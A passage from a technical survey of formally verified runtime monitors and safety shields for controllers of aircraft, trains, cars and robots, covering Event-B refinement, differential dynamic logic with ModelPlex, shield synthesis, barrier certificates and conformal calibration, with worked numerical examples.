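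In load tests on a desktop computer, the validator checked 400 random routes of 25 points each in under ten seconds. Comparing every pair of segments would take about 46 million comparisons. The team considered 250 routes a cautious upper limit for real use, since one operator would control at most four aircraft and would typically have fewer than fifteen others within about 75 kilometres. The validator is fast enough to check plans before the station sends them, but the timings do not show how the system would respond to an aircraft that departed from its plan or to an unreliable radio link.

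### What a lost confirmation requires

Suppose A is flying to the east field and the ground station redirects it to the north field. A switches to the new route and confirms, but the confirmation never arrives. The cache still contains A's route to the east field, and *pending* contains the one to the north. A is flying one of these two routes, so both invariants hold and the validator will not approve a conflicting route for B.

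But the validator will not approve any other route either. In the model, the station can send new commands only when *pending* is empty, and A's command stays there forever because its confirmation never arrives. If B has to avoid an unexpected aircraft, the station cannot send B a new route.

Dropping A's command after a time-out would be dangerous, because the validator would treat the north field as free and might send B there at noon, just as A arrives. Assuming that A has received the command would also be dangerous. If the radio had lost the command instead of the confirmation, A would still be flying to the east field, and the validator might send B there. The ground station receives no confirmation in either case, so it has to keep both of A's routes reserved until it gets more information.

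The next refinement could use repeated attempts. After a time-out the station sends the command again, and an aircraft that is already on the new route simply confirms again. Modelling the loss takes some care, because a new event in Event-B may not change an old variable such as the set of confirmations. The developer can replace this set with two, linked by the gluing invariant

$$\mathit{confirms} = \mathit{arriving}\cup\mathit{lost}.$$

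A loss moves A from *arriving* to *lost*, and a repeated confirmation moves it back. The union of *arriving* and *lost* stays the same, so the old model's variable does not change. The station can now receive a confirmation only if A is in *arriving*, a condition that implies the old guard. Lost commands can be modelled the same way.

Repeating commands creates a new problem because a confirmation in the 2017 model identifies only the aircraft. Suppose A's first confirmation is merely slow, so the station repeats its command and A confirms twice. The station accepts one confirmation and sends A a new command to fly to the south field. The other confirmation then arrives, and the validator records that A is flying south when it is still flying north. To prevent this, each command needs a number that the aircraft repeats in its confirmation.

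The station must also be able to send commands to B while A is silent. The validator could permit a new command for any aircraft that has none pending, provided that the cache, the pending commands and the new route are consistent with one another. The safety invariants would still hold, but the new guard is weaker than the old one, so the change is not a refinement. The developers would have to go back to the model that introduced *pending* and redo the affected proofs from there.

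If A never answers, the station will eventually have to stop trying. The designer could then add a layer with a weaker guarantee, under which A's commands might not take effect but no other aircraft receives a route that conflicts with either of A's two possible routes. This requires A to keep to one of those routes even after losing contact.

### Failures that nobody adds back

A lost confirmation does not violate the first model's guarantee, because that guarantee covers only separation. If the first model had also guaranteed that the station could always send an aircraft a new route, the loss would have made the guarantee false, and the developers would have had to revise every model in the chain.

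Some postponed failures do invalidate the separation guarantee. One is time drift, which Bogdiukiewicz and colleagues also mention as a subject for later work. The validator accepts two aircraft crossing the same point 30 seconds apart, but if the first is 30 seconds late, they meet there. The proofs remain correct because they apply only to aircraft that fly their routes exactly on time.

If each aircraft may be up to 5 seconds early or late at 20 metres per second, it may be up to 100 metres from its planned position, so the designer can easily fix this problem by adding 200 metres to the required separation. The proofs need no changes because they hold for any separation that is not negative. However, someone has to notice the problem first, and the validator will then reject more routes.

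No proof obligation reveals that a failure is missing from the model. Iliasov and colleagues require the assumptions of a system's modes to cover every possible state, which prevents a designer from defining a failure and forgetting to specify what the system does next. But the check covers only the variables in the model. If no variable represents a late aircraft, the modes can cover every state without accounting for lateness. Lopatkin's early failure event and the assumption-by-assumption review of Burns and colleagues make omissions easier to notice, but both depend on people who know what can go wrong.

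Handlers can be faulty too. Iliasov and colleagues cite Flaviu Cristian's report that design faults in exception handling and recovery caused up to two thirds of failures in telephone switching systems. This code is harder to test than the rest because it runs only when something else has gone wrong. A developer who adds the handlers by refinement has to prove that they preserve the same invariants as the normal behaviour, so the proof covers even a handler that has never run.

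## Deriving the running check and the override from a proof

The proofs of the route validator left out some details of its C program. A mistake in translating a model into code makes the monitor wrong even though the proof still holds. For systems that move continuously, differential dynamic logic (dL) and a method called ModelPlex close much of the gap between model and code. An engineer proves a model safe, and further proof steps turn the same model into the formula that the monitor evaluates in every cycle.

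### A permissive controller and its proof

dL describes software and physics in one small programming language. Its programs have only a few building blocks:

- $x := e$ gives $x$ the value of $e$, and $x := *$ gives it any real value at all.
- $?Q$ lets the run continue only if $Q$ is true.
- $x' = f(x)\ \&\ Q$ follows a differential equation for any length of time, as long as $Q$ stays true.
- $\alpha \cup \beta$ runs either program, $\alpha;\beta$ runs one and then the other, and $\alpha^*$ repeats $\alpha$ any number of times.

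The formula $[\alpha]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true after every possible run of $\alpha$.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the example of a train at position $x$ with speed $v$ that must stop before a point $e$ on the track. It can brake at rate $B$ or accelerate at rate $A$, and its controller acts at least once every $T$ seconds:

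$$\mathit{Ctrl} \equiv (a:=-B)\ \cup\ \Big(?\big(x+vT+\tfrac12AT^2+\tfrac{(v+AT)^2}{2B}\le e\big);\ a:=A\Big)$$

$$\mathit{Plant} \equiv t:=0;\ \{x'=v,\ v'=a,\ t'=1\ \&\ t\le T\wedge v\ge0\}$$

With $A$, $B$ and $T$ all positive, the theorem is

$$x+\tfrac{v^2}{2B}\le e \;\Rightarrow\; [(\mathit{Ctrl};\mathit{Plant})^*]\; x\le e.$$

This controller is deliberately permissive. It may brake at any time and accelerate whenever there is room, but the model doesn't specify when it should do either, so it would drive poorly by itself. However, the proof covers every controller that always picks one of the permitted options, including a neural network trained for speed, energy use and comfort.

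The invariant is the stopping condition from the car example, here $x+v^2/2B\le e$. While the train brakes, the left-hand side stays constant because the position increases exactly as fast as the braking distance shrinks. While the train accelerates, the left-hand side grows, but within $T$ seconds it cannot exceed the value that the guard has already compared with $e$. The invariant implies $x\le e$ because a braking distance is never negative. A run of *Plant* may end at any moment, so the theorem also covers the time between control cycles, which the plain Event-B model of the stopping car left out.

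### From the model to a formula

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, base the running check on one question: could the proved controller have done what the real controller just did? Write $x^+$, $v^+$ and $a^+$ for the values after the real controller has acted, and $\langle\alpha\rangle\varphi$ for "at least one run of $\alpha$ ends with $\varphi$ true". For the train, the question becomes

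$$\langle\mathit{Ctrl}\rangle\,(x=x^+\wedge v=v^+\wedge a=a^+).$$

A monitor cannot evaluate this directly, because it contains a program. The rules of dL remove the program piece by piece. A choice becomes "or", a test becomes "and", and an assignment becomes a substitution. What remains is arithmetic:

$$x^+=x\ \wedge\ v^+=v\ \wedge\ \Big(a^+=-B\ \vee\ \big(a^+=A\wedge x+vT+\tfrac12AT^2+\tfrac{(v+AT)^2}{2B}\le e\big)\Big).$$

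Each step of the transformation is itself a proof step, so a command that satisfies the formula has the theorem's guarantee behind it.

Suppose a network always asks to accelerate, the fallback controller always brakes, $A=B=2$ metres per second squared, and $T$ is one second.

| Second | Distance left (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance needed to accelerate (m) | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 10 | 47 | Accelerate |
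| 1 | 49 | 12 | 62 | Brake |
| 2 | 38 | 10 | 47 | Brake |
| 3 | 29 | 8 | 34 | Brake |
| 4 | 22 | 6 | 23 | Brake |
| 5 | 17 | 4 | 14 | Accelerate |

Unlike the switch in the stopping car, the monitor looks only one cycle ahead, because it replaces a bad command before the command takes effect.

The check takes very little computation in each cycle. Mitsch explains in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that the difficult reasoning happens before the system runs, and that the finished formula contains no quantifiers or programs. However, *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* notes that these formulas are not obviously executable, because they calculate with real numbers. Computers round real numbers, and rounding could turn a narrow rejection into an acceptance. The tool VeriPhy addresses this by generating the monitor's code with provably correct machine arithmetic.

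*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) compares two ways to use the formula. VeriPhy checks the network's chosen action and substitutes the fallback controller's action if the check fails. Justified speculative control instead works with networks that produce a probability for every action, as many do. It tests the actions against the formula and takes the most probable one that passes.

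The difference would matter at second 1 if the train could also hold its speed. Holding speed needs 12 metres for the next second and 36 for braking, 48 in all, and the train has 49. If the network gives acceleration a probability of 0.6, holding speed 0.3 and braking 0.1, an override brakes and justified speculative control holds the speed. Both actions are safe for the coming cycle, but holding speed is closer to acceleration, the network's most probable action.

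### When the physical model stops fitting

The formula above checks the controller's action but assumes that the train will respond as *Plant* describes, so Mitsch and Platzer derive a separate check on the physics. Their slides on the method list three questions for each cycle: whether the model is still adequate, whether the control choice is safe, and whether it will remain safe until the next cycle.

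For the train, the check on the physics compares two successive sensor readings. After one second of braking from 12 metres per second with 49 metres left, the model predicts 10 metres per second and 38 metres left. Suppose the sensors report 11 metres per second and 37.5 metres, because wet rails have halved the braking rate. No run of *Plant* could have produced these values. (A practical check has to tolerate some measurement error.)

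The two failures justify different responses. If the network commands acceleration without enough room, the theorem still applies, and braking will stop the train in time. If the readings do not fit the model, the theorem no longer applies. Braking may still be the best response, but at the reduced rate the train needs 60.5 metres to stop and has only 37.5. Mitsch and Platzer guarantee safety after such a failure only if the designer has bounded how far reality can depart from the model and included a margin for it. Otherwise the fallback starts as early as possible but has no safety guarantee.

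Justified speculative control enforces the safety check only while the surroundings behave as modelled. When they don't, the network may take any action. This makes some sense, because a proof about the wrong model is no reason to prefer the fallback controller's action. But it seems a risky default in a vehicle with a sensible emergency brake.

A monitor can fail to fit its plant from the start, as happened with a US Army off-road vehicle. In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues trained a network to drive through a series of points, each with a required heading and a speed limit. They proved that a set of safe actions keeps the vehicle in a safe state. They also proved that a safe action always exists until the vehicle reaches the next point, so the monitor can never reject every action.

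In a simple simulation, the network reached over 99% of the feasible points, and the monitor worked. The real vehicle's controls were less responsive and less accurate than the simulated ones, and the proof assumed that steering changes instantly. Kopylov and colleagues retrained the network on a more accurate simulation, and the testers preferred it to the existing controller in most respects. The monitor, however, did not apply to the real vehicle. The proof had taken several person-months, and the researchers doubted that the same manual approach would extend to friction, delays and uneven ground.

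Kopylov and colleagues' first safety condition was also too cautious and classified too many of the route planner's points as unreachable, so they relaxed it and proved the new version. The trained networks still tended to learn a less restrictive notion of safety than the formal one. The researchers suspected that the formal condition could be relaxed further but had not proved it.

### Learning the plant's limits while running

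A cautious model is safe, but it makes the monitor block some actions that would also have been safe. If the train's designers had assumed a braking rate of only 1 metre per second squared, to allow for wet rails, accelerating at second 0 would have required 83 metres instead of 47, and the monitor would have blocked it even on dry days.

Feng and colleagues reply with a proof that contains bounds instead of fixed numbers. In their second train model, the network commands an acceleration $u$ between $-B$ and $A$, but the train's actual acceleration is $\theta u+\varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. The shield stores a lower bound $\underline\theta$ and upper bounds $\bar\theta$ and $\bar\varphi$. It allows $u$ if

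$$x+vT+\tfrac12(\bar\theta u+\bar\varphi)T^2+\frac{\big(v+(\bar\theta u+\bar\varphi)T\big)^2}{2(\underline\theta B-\bar\varphi)}\le e.$$

The numerator uses the strongest acceleration the train might have, and the denominator uses the weakest braking. Suppose the shield starts with $\underline\theta=0.6$, $\bar\theta=1.4$ and $\bar\varphi=0.2$, and the train is 60 metres from $e$, moving at 10 metres per second. Full acceleration would require 96 metres, so the shield blocks it. If measurements then tighten the bounds to 0.9, 1.1 and 0.05, the requirement falls to 54 metres and the shield allows the same command.

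The measurements are noisy accelerations. If a command of 0 produces a reading of 0.1 and a command of 2 produces 1.9, the slope between them gives an estimate of 0.9 for $\theta$. The shield combines many such pairs and uses the known spread of the noise to calculate a bound that holds with high probability. The designer has to prove that each inference rule is sound and that tighter bounds can only enlarge the set of safe states. Without the second proof, a state that the shield had treated as safe could become unsafe when the bounds tighten.

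The same framework handles quantities that vary along the track, such as the effect of a slope. If the effect is at most 0.3 metres per second squared at one point and can change by at most 0.001 per metre of track, it is at most 0.4 a hundred metres later. The shield therefore loosens an old bound as the train moves and tightens it again after a new measurement.

The drawback is that the guarantee becomes probabilistic and depends on the assumed form of the noise. Feng and colleagues treat the permitted risk as a safety budget and show that an agent can learn to manage it.

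### Computing a shield as a game

In dL, a person usually has to find the invariant, but shield synthesis computes it if the system has a finite model. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method as a game in which the controller chooses an action and the environment chooses among the states that action could lead to. The controller wins if the system never enters an unsafe state.

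Let $f(s,u)$ be the set of states that might follow from action $u$ in state $s$. For any set of states $S$, define

$$\mathit{CPre}(S)=\{s : \exists u,\ f(s,u)\subseteq S\}.$$

$\mathit{CPre}(S)$ is the set of states from which some action is certain to lead into $S$. The algorithm starts with $S$ as the set of all safe states and repeatedly removes any state that is not in $\mathit{CPre}(S)$, until nothing changes. The controller can stay safe forever from any state that remains.

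For example, one car follows another, with five possible gaps between them. The car ahead may brake at any time, so some actions have two possible results.

| Gap now | After speeding up | After braking |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | Wide or medium | Wide |
| Medium | Medium or short | Wide or medium |
| Short | Critical | Medium or critical |
| Critical | Crash | Crash |
| Crash | Crash | Crash |

The algorithm begins with every state except "crash":

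1. From "critical", both actions lead to a crash, so the algorithm removes "critical".
2. From "short", speeding up leads to "critical", and braking might. The algorithm removes "short".
3. From "medium", braking leads to "wide" or "medium". From "wide", both actions stay within the same pair. The algorithm removes nothing and stops.

The shield permits both actions when the gap is wide and only braking when it is medium. It never lets the gap become short, because the car ahead could then make braking fail, even though braking would often work. Every remaining state has at least one permitted action, so no separate fallback controller is necessary.

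Such a shield is also as permissive as the model allows. Corsi and colleagues prove that it intervenes only when the proposed action could take the system out of the set from which safety is guaranteed. Any remaining overcaution comes from the model. To apply the method to a robot, they divide its continuous positions and headings into a grid, where one risky point can cause a whole cell to be treated as unsafe. A finer grid makes the shield less cautious but takes longer to process. The number of cells also multiplies with every variable. With ten cells per variable, three variables give a thousand cells and six give a million. This is one reason to use learned barrier functions, which a later section covers.

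When a shield rejects an action, it must choose a permitted one instead. Corsi and colleagues use the one numerically closest to the original. They note that this may be a poor choice in the long run, and that choosing the best replacement is an open problem.

### Changing the specification or the plant

A shield computed for one specification may be useless after the specification changes. For a robot exploring an unfamiliar building, the specification changes whenever the robot sees another obstacle. If its surroundings consist of 400 grid cells, any of which might be blocked, preparing a shield for each arrangement would mean solving $2^{400}$ games.

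Corsi and colleagues solve one game per cell in advance and combine the results as obstacles appear. The combined shield first permits only the actions that all the relevant shields permit, which can leave a state with no permitted action. Suppose the following car belongs to a convoy and must also never let the gap become wide. At a medium gap, the shield for that rule permits only speeding up, whereas the crash shield permits only braking. The algorithm removes states with no permitted action, then any state that can no longer avoid them, and so on. In this case no states remain, so the designer learns that the two rules cannot both be guaranteed.

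The robot also needs a safe way to switch shields. Its current shield treats everything outside the visible square as an obstacle, so the robot could stay inside the square forever if necessary. If a new shield does not cover the robot's position, the robot keeps using the old one. The argument assumes that obstacles do not move.

Preparation took about 3 minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 on the finest. During the simulated runs, each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, up to five times faster than computing a shield from scratch. But the robot's model advances in steps of a tenth of a second, so the slower updates would arrive many steps late. The robot never hit anything, though it sometimes got stuck, which Corsi and colleagues describe as a known problem with shields.

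*Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies* (Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues, 2025) deals with a change of plant. A universal safety controller comes from the specification. It attaches a condition on the plant, called a prophecy, to each possible output, and the output is correct if the plant meets that condition. In the paper's example, a scheduler assigns tasks to two processors and must never give a task to a busy one. Alternating between the processors works if each task takes exactly one step, but may fail on other hardware. The universal controller can assign a task to either processor as long as that processor is not busy.

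An earlier version computed the exact conditions, which were large and hard to read. The 2025 version learns short formulas from a few example plants. The formulas are in computation tree logic, a temporal logic that can distinguish what happens in all possible futures from what happens in some. A learned formula can be wrong about a new plant. For example, if the hardware signals "busy" only after an overload, the scheduler's condition comes too late. The method therefore checks the finished controller against a model of the new plant. If the check fails, it adds that plant to the examples and relearns the formulas.

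For a robot avoiding obstacles on a grid, the learned controller came from a single two-by-two example. The method was more than ten times faster than both the exact version and ordinary synthesis on this task, and up to eight times faster than ordinary synthesis on a benchmark about granting requests. The safety guarantee comes entirely from the final check, so the method still needs an accurate model of each new plant.

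### The highway case study

Prebet and colleagues applied the whole dL method to the 2025 ABZ conference's shared case study, in which a neural network drives a car on a highway. Their model has two cars in one lane. The network's car reacts at least every $T$ seconds and can always brake at some minimum rate, while the other car may accelerate or brake at any time within its limits. The proof shows that the cars never collide, however long the trip.

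The proved controller chooses an acceleration, but the network outputs scores for braking, idling and accelerating, and the action with the highest score is taken. Prebet and colleagues wrote a second model that includes these scores and proved that it refines the first, so the safety theorem also holds for the second. They then derived the monitor formula from the second model. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for dL, checked each proof in under two minutes.

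With the study's constants, the formula gives specific minimum distances. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the car ahead can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the network's car can rely on only 3. Cars are 5 metres long and the reaction time is one second. The distance between the fronts of the two cars must exceed 31.7 metres to guarantee that braking will avoid a collision, 51.7 metres to allow idling for another second, and 91.7 metres to allow accelerating at 5 metres per second squared for that second. At 60 metres, therefore, the monitor accepts idling and rejects acceleration.

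Connecting these results to the simulator, an open-source program called highway-env, exposed several disagreements with the written specification:

- In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the configuration used for the supplied networks, it lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would "brake" to a target of 15, and speed up.
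- The specification allows for weak brakes, but the simulator always gave the network's car full braking power.
- Simulated cars ahead rarely braked hard, although the specification permits it.
- Speeds occasionally went outside the specified range.

The safety proof did not apply to the supplied networks because their actions had a different meaning, so Prebet and colleagues trained a new network that controls acceleration directly. They also had to weaken the check on the physical model. The full check would have found a mismatch in most states and switched off justified speculative control, so they checked only whether the current state satisfied the invariant. This keeps the shield working, but a car whose brakes respond badly can pass the check until it has already lost its safety margin.

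They then ran the new network from 1,000 starting states in which a collision was avoidable, with a car ahead that braked hard and weak brakes on the network's own car. It crashed in 996. Both the override and justified speculative control prevented every crash. Either method also raised the average reward, which measures driving performance, from 5.44 to 16.47. Justified speculative control idled in 6.3% of steps and the override never did, but this extra freedom did not increase the reward in this test. In the simulator's ordinary traffic, justified speculative control matched the best reward of the versions tested.

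A verifier can also use the monitor formula to check the network before it drives. It searches for any state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's action violates the formula. For the first network, the verifier found 14,917 regions of such states in 3.6 hours, and simulations started from them produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic.

Prebet and colleagues trained a second, smaller network in simulated traffic where cars ahead often made emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with hard-braking traffic. The verifier still found 11,059 bad regions, and simulations started in those regions produced 8,713 crashes in the same kind of traffic. The crash-free test runs were therefore weak evidence of safety, even though they concentrated on the dangerous case.

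In a few of the crashes, 181 in ordinary traffic and 40 with hard braking, the car would have crashed even if it had braked, which the theorem rules out. These crashes came from the simulator, which calculates motion in short time steps, and they disappeared when the steps were made shorter. When the model and the simulator disagreed, Prebet and colleagues generally relied on the written specification to treat the model as correct. They acknowledge that other projects may not have such a document.

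### Training a controller under a shield

Engineers can also use a shield during training, so that the network does not crash while it learns. But the network may learn to rely on the shield. Suppose the train's network requests acceleration at 49 metres and 12 metres per second, the shield brakes instead, and the training program rewards the smooth stop that follows. The program credits that reward to the network's request, which would have taken the train past $e$. Training therefore does not discourage such requests, and the network would be dangerous without the shield. Even with the shield, it may drive badly, because the fallback controller makes many of the decisions. Mitsch also objects that confining training to actions that engineers have already verified limits what the network can discover.

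He responds to frequent intervention by building the monitor into the reward. The formula compares the distance left with the distance needed, and the difference is a safety margin, much like the robustness of a signal temporal logic formula. For the request to accelerate, the margin is $49-62=-13$ metres. The training program can penalise the network for requesting an action with a negative margin, even though the shield prevented the overrun.

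Kopylov and colleagues did not penalise unsafe requests in this way, because they wanted to see what the network would learn about safety by itself. Prebet and colleagues used the shield only after training. Neither experiment measures how much a network comes to depend on a shield, or how well a penalty prevents this dependence. A developer can test for it by counting interventions throughout training and by running the network in simulation with the shield switched off.

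The stronger test is to have the verifier search for states in which the network violates the formula. If it finds none, the network is safe without the shield, as far as the model is accurate. But the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the network, and the second highway network had only two layers of 16 neurons. For larger networks the shield has to stay on, and the bad regions that a partial search finds can serve as further training examples.

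## Monitoring when the state is uncertain

The monitors described so far use the true distance and speed. A real monitor has only a GPS reading, a radar echo or the output of a network that processes camera images, and any of these can be wrong. A proof about the true distance does not cover a monitor that evaluates the same formula on an estimate.

### A margin for bounded errors

If the designer knows how large the errors can be, the monitor can assume the worst state consistent with its readings. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) proves in differential dynamic logic that this works for wheeled robots. In its model, the controller uses a measured position that is never more than $\Delta$ from the robot's true position. Adding $\Delta$ to the distance the controller requires is enough to restore the proof. The paper also covers errors in speed,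 as well as motors and brakes that respond more weakly than they should.

Take the car again, with one-second cycles and with acceleration $a$ and braking rate $b$ both 2 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second, it needs 47 metres to accelerate for one more cycle and still stop at the mark. Now suppose the estimated distance $\hat d$ may be wrong by $\Delta_d=2$ metres and the estimated speed $\hat v$ by $\Delta_v=0.5$ metres per second. The monitor has to subtract the first error from the distance and add the second to the speed:

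$$\hat d-\Delta_d \;\ge\; (\hat v+\Delta_v)+\tfrac12a+\frac{(\hat v+\Delta_v+a)^2}{2b}.$$

The right-hand side is $10.5+1+39.1=50.6$ metres, so the estimated distance must be at least 52.6 metres. The errors add 5.6 metres, 2 from position and 3.6 from speed. At 30 metres per second they would add 10.6 metres, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

Errors can also lead a controller to choose the wrong action. *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi, Salay et al., 2021) gives the example of a pool heater that must leave the water between 30 and 40 degrees, using a sensor that may be wrong by up to 3 degrees. If the water is at 32 and the sensor reads 29, the controller may heat it by 11 degrees, to 43 instead of the intended 40. The paper's tool keeps the true and perceived temperatures as separate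 variables in an Event-B model and rewrites the guards to allow only actions that are safe at every true temperature consistent with the reading. When the sensor reads 29, the true temperature is between 26 and 32, so the heater can safely add 4 to 8 degrees.

If the error exceeds 5 degrees, no temperature change would be safe across the whole range. The designer then has to buy a better sensor or relax the invariant.

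These repairs need a bound on the error that holds for every reading. A GPS receiver's specification may give one, but nobody can give one for a network that estimates distance from camera images, because an unfamiliar image can produce an error of any size. Suppose the largest error on 1,000 test images was 2 metres and the designer uses this as the bound. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the network reports 53 metres when the true distance is 33, the monitor lets the car accelerate. A second later the car has 22 metres left and needs 36 to stop. A bound wide enough for every possible image would make the monitor reject almost every action.

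### Barrier certificates

A margin is also useful only if the designer knows the boundary from which to measure it. For the car, the boundary lies where the distance left equals the braking distance. A barrier certificate generalises this idea. It is a function $B$ of the state that separates safe states from unsafe ones and cannot cross zero as the system moves. It has to satisfy three conditions:

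- $B(x)\ge 0$ in every state where the system may start.
- $B(x)<0$ in every unsafe state.
- $\dot B(x)+\kappa(B(x))\ge 0$ wherever $B(x)\ge 0$.

Here $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes as the system moves, and $\kappa$ is an increasing function with $\kappa(0)=0$. The third condition lets $B$ fall quickly while it is large but stops it from falling when it reaches zero.

For the car, $B=d-v^2/(2b)$ works. $B$ stays constant under full braking and falls by $2v$ per second under full acceleration. Let $\kappa(B)=B$. With 60 metres left at 10 metres per second, $B$ is 35 and full acceleration would reduce it by 20 per second, which the condition allows. With 49 metres left at 12 metres per second, $B$ is 13 and full acceleration would reduce it by 24 per second, so the controller has to choose gentler acceleration or brake.

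For complicated systems, such a formula is hard to find by hand, and the grids used in shield synthesis become too large. Engineers therefore train a neural network to serve as $B$, often together with the controller. As Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) explain in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, training penalises both networks whenever one of the conditions fails at a sampled state. This moves them towards a valid certificate, but the conditions may still fail at states that were not sampled.

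When the plant's equations are unknown, Yu and colleagues check the conditions at the states a running system visits, using successive readings to estimate $\dot B$. They then retrain the networks on the states where a condition failed. Even if a run has no violations, the conditions may still fail at states the system did not visit.

### Verifying a certificate just ahead of the system

If the equations are known, a verifier can try to prove the conditions for every state, but the time this takes grows quickly with the size of the network. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) reports that a full check took 50 seconds for a barrier network with two layers of 8 neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. For a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, the check had not finished after two hours. A single run visits only a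 tiny part of the state space, so most of this work is unnecessary.

Their monitor therefore verifies only the region that the system could soon reach:

1. From the current state, the plant's equations and the limits on the controller's commands, it calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach within a chosen horizon.
2. If the region contains no unsafe state, the system carries on.
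3. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and the unsafe one for the boundary where $B=0$. The network is linear on each of many small pieces of the state space, so the barrier conditions on one piece become linear inequalities.
4. The monitor checks the pieces of the boundary that the region touches. If any of them fails, it triggers a fail-safe response, such as a fallback controller.

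In every run, as long as the verdict stays positive, the certificate's conditions are guaranteed to hold along the system's actual path up to the horizon. This guarantee requires exact observations of the state and a correct model of the plant, so the method handles uncertainty about the certificate but not about the state. Each check must also finish before the next observation.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another, with 323 random starting states. For a 16-layer network whose certificate was invalid, the monitor found violations in 5 runs with a 4-second horizon and in 181 with a 20-second horizon. A longer horizon covers more states, including many that the satellite would never have visited. The checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, well within the satellite's 100-millisecond control cycle. However, the soundness theorem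 assumes that every check finishes in time, and a low average does not guarantee this. A warning may also come too late if the system is already close to the boundary.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration replaces an unknown worst-case error with a margin measured on trial runs. For a network that estimates the distance to the mark, it works as follows:

1. Engineers record $n$ runs that they did not use for training, with the true distance measured by other means.
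2. From each run they take one number, such as how far the network overestimated the distance at a random moment. Underestimates count as zero.
3. They sort the numbers and choose an acceptable failure rate $\alpha$. The margin is the number in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In operation, the monitor subtracts the margin from each estimate.

With 99 runs and $\alpha=10\%$, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that is 1.8 metres, an estimate of 50 metres becomes a lower bound of 48.2 metres. The bound is correct with probability at least 90%, because the error in a new run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. This argument does not depend on how the network works or how its errors are distributed, but it requires the new run to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the runs is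 equally likely. The assumption fails if, for example, the car is calibrated in summer and driven in snow.

The 90% is an average over runs. A sensor margin based on a true worst-case bound holds on every run, whereas a conformal margin may fail completely on one run in ten, and those may be the runs in fog. If hazards occur in fewer than 10% of runs, a monitor could be wrong about every hazard and still satisfy the guarantee. The method also needs at least $1/\alpha-1$ runs of data for a failure rate of $\alpha$, so a rate of one in a million would take 999,999 runs.

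### Reading safety quantities from images

In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) apply conformal calibration to a monitor that receives only images. They also want to be able to change the specification without retraining the network. They write requirements, such as "the clearance has been sufficient throughout the last four steps", in a form of signal temporal logic that refers to the past.

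The network takes the latest images, each 64 by 64 pixels, and estimates 70 robustness values, the signed margins by which requirements hold or fail. These are the smallest and largest values of seven basic quantities, including clearance in several directions and a speed margin, within five time windows of different lengths. Requirements about these quantities in these windows can be joined with "and" and "or", and the robustness of the result is computed by taking minimums and maximums of the 70 values. Neither operation can enlarge an error, so if all 70 lower bounds are correct, the lower bound for every such combination is also correct, and one calibration covers them all.

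Hoxha and colleagues offer two versions of the guarantee. In the first, with probability at least 90%, the bounds are correct at one randomly chosen moment of a new run. In the second, with the same probability, they are correct at every moment of the run. The second version uses the largest error in each calibration run instead of the error at a random moment, which makes the margin much wider.

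The experiments tested the monitor on a simulated robot at a crossroads and on driving data from Waymo, with 1,066 recorded traffic scenes for calibration and 567 for testing. The Waymo images were overhead views drawn from recorded vehicle positions, so the experiment did not test perception through a car's own cameras. Each reported margin was specific to one requirement. Engineers can recalculate these margins from stored errors without new data, but the margins may be narrower than the shared margin that covers every requirement at once.

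For a requirement about the distance ahead over four steps, the random-moment margin was 0.82, and the monitor certified 96.9% of moments as safe. With the whole-run guarantee, the margin rose to 6.36 and the share of moments certified as safe fell to 64.1%. A second approach estimates only the seven current values and keeps a history of them. At the crossroads, its random-moment margin was narrower than the first approach's for the shortest window but four times as wide for the longest.

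Coverage is a poor measure of missed hazards, as the results for one of the Waymo requirements show. The vehicles violated this requirement at only 4% of moments. With the random-moment guarantee, the monitor certified 85.0% of all moments as safe, and 98.5% of those certificates were correct. The wrong certificates made up 1.3% of all moments, well below the permitted 10%, but they included 31.9% of the unsafe moments. With the whole-run guarantee, the monitor certified no unsafe moments in the test, but it certified only 52.0% of all moments.

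The requirements refer to the past, so a certificate that the clearance has been sufficient does not show that the car can still stop. To use this monitor in a Simplex switch, the designer would have to make recoverability one of the basic quantities, for example the distance left minus the distance needed to stop.

### Accumulating evidence against a barrier

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a learned barrier while the system runs, without a calibration set or a model of the plant. The barrier, written $R$ here, uses the opposite sign convention from $B$ and allows for random disturbances. It is never negative and is at least 1 in unsafe states, and its expected next value must never exceed its current value. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe states is at most the starting value $R_0$.

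The monitor tests the last condition. One rise in $R$ proves nothing, because a disturbance may have caused it, so the monitor keeps a running score that works like a gambler's capital. It starts at $M_0=1$ and changes after every step:

$$M_{t+1}=M_t\,\big(1+\lambda_t(R_{t+1}-R_t)\big).$$

The monitor must set the stake $\lambda_t$ before $R_{t+1}$ is known. With a stake of 5, a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 multiplies the score by 1.1, and a fall back to 0.10 multiplies it by 0.9. The monitor raises its stake after sustained increases and stops betting after a recent decline. Capping the stake at $1/R_t$ keeps the score from becoming negative.

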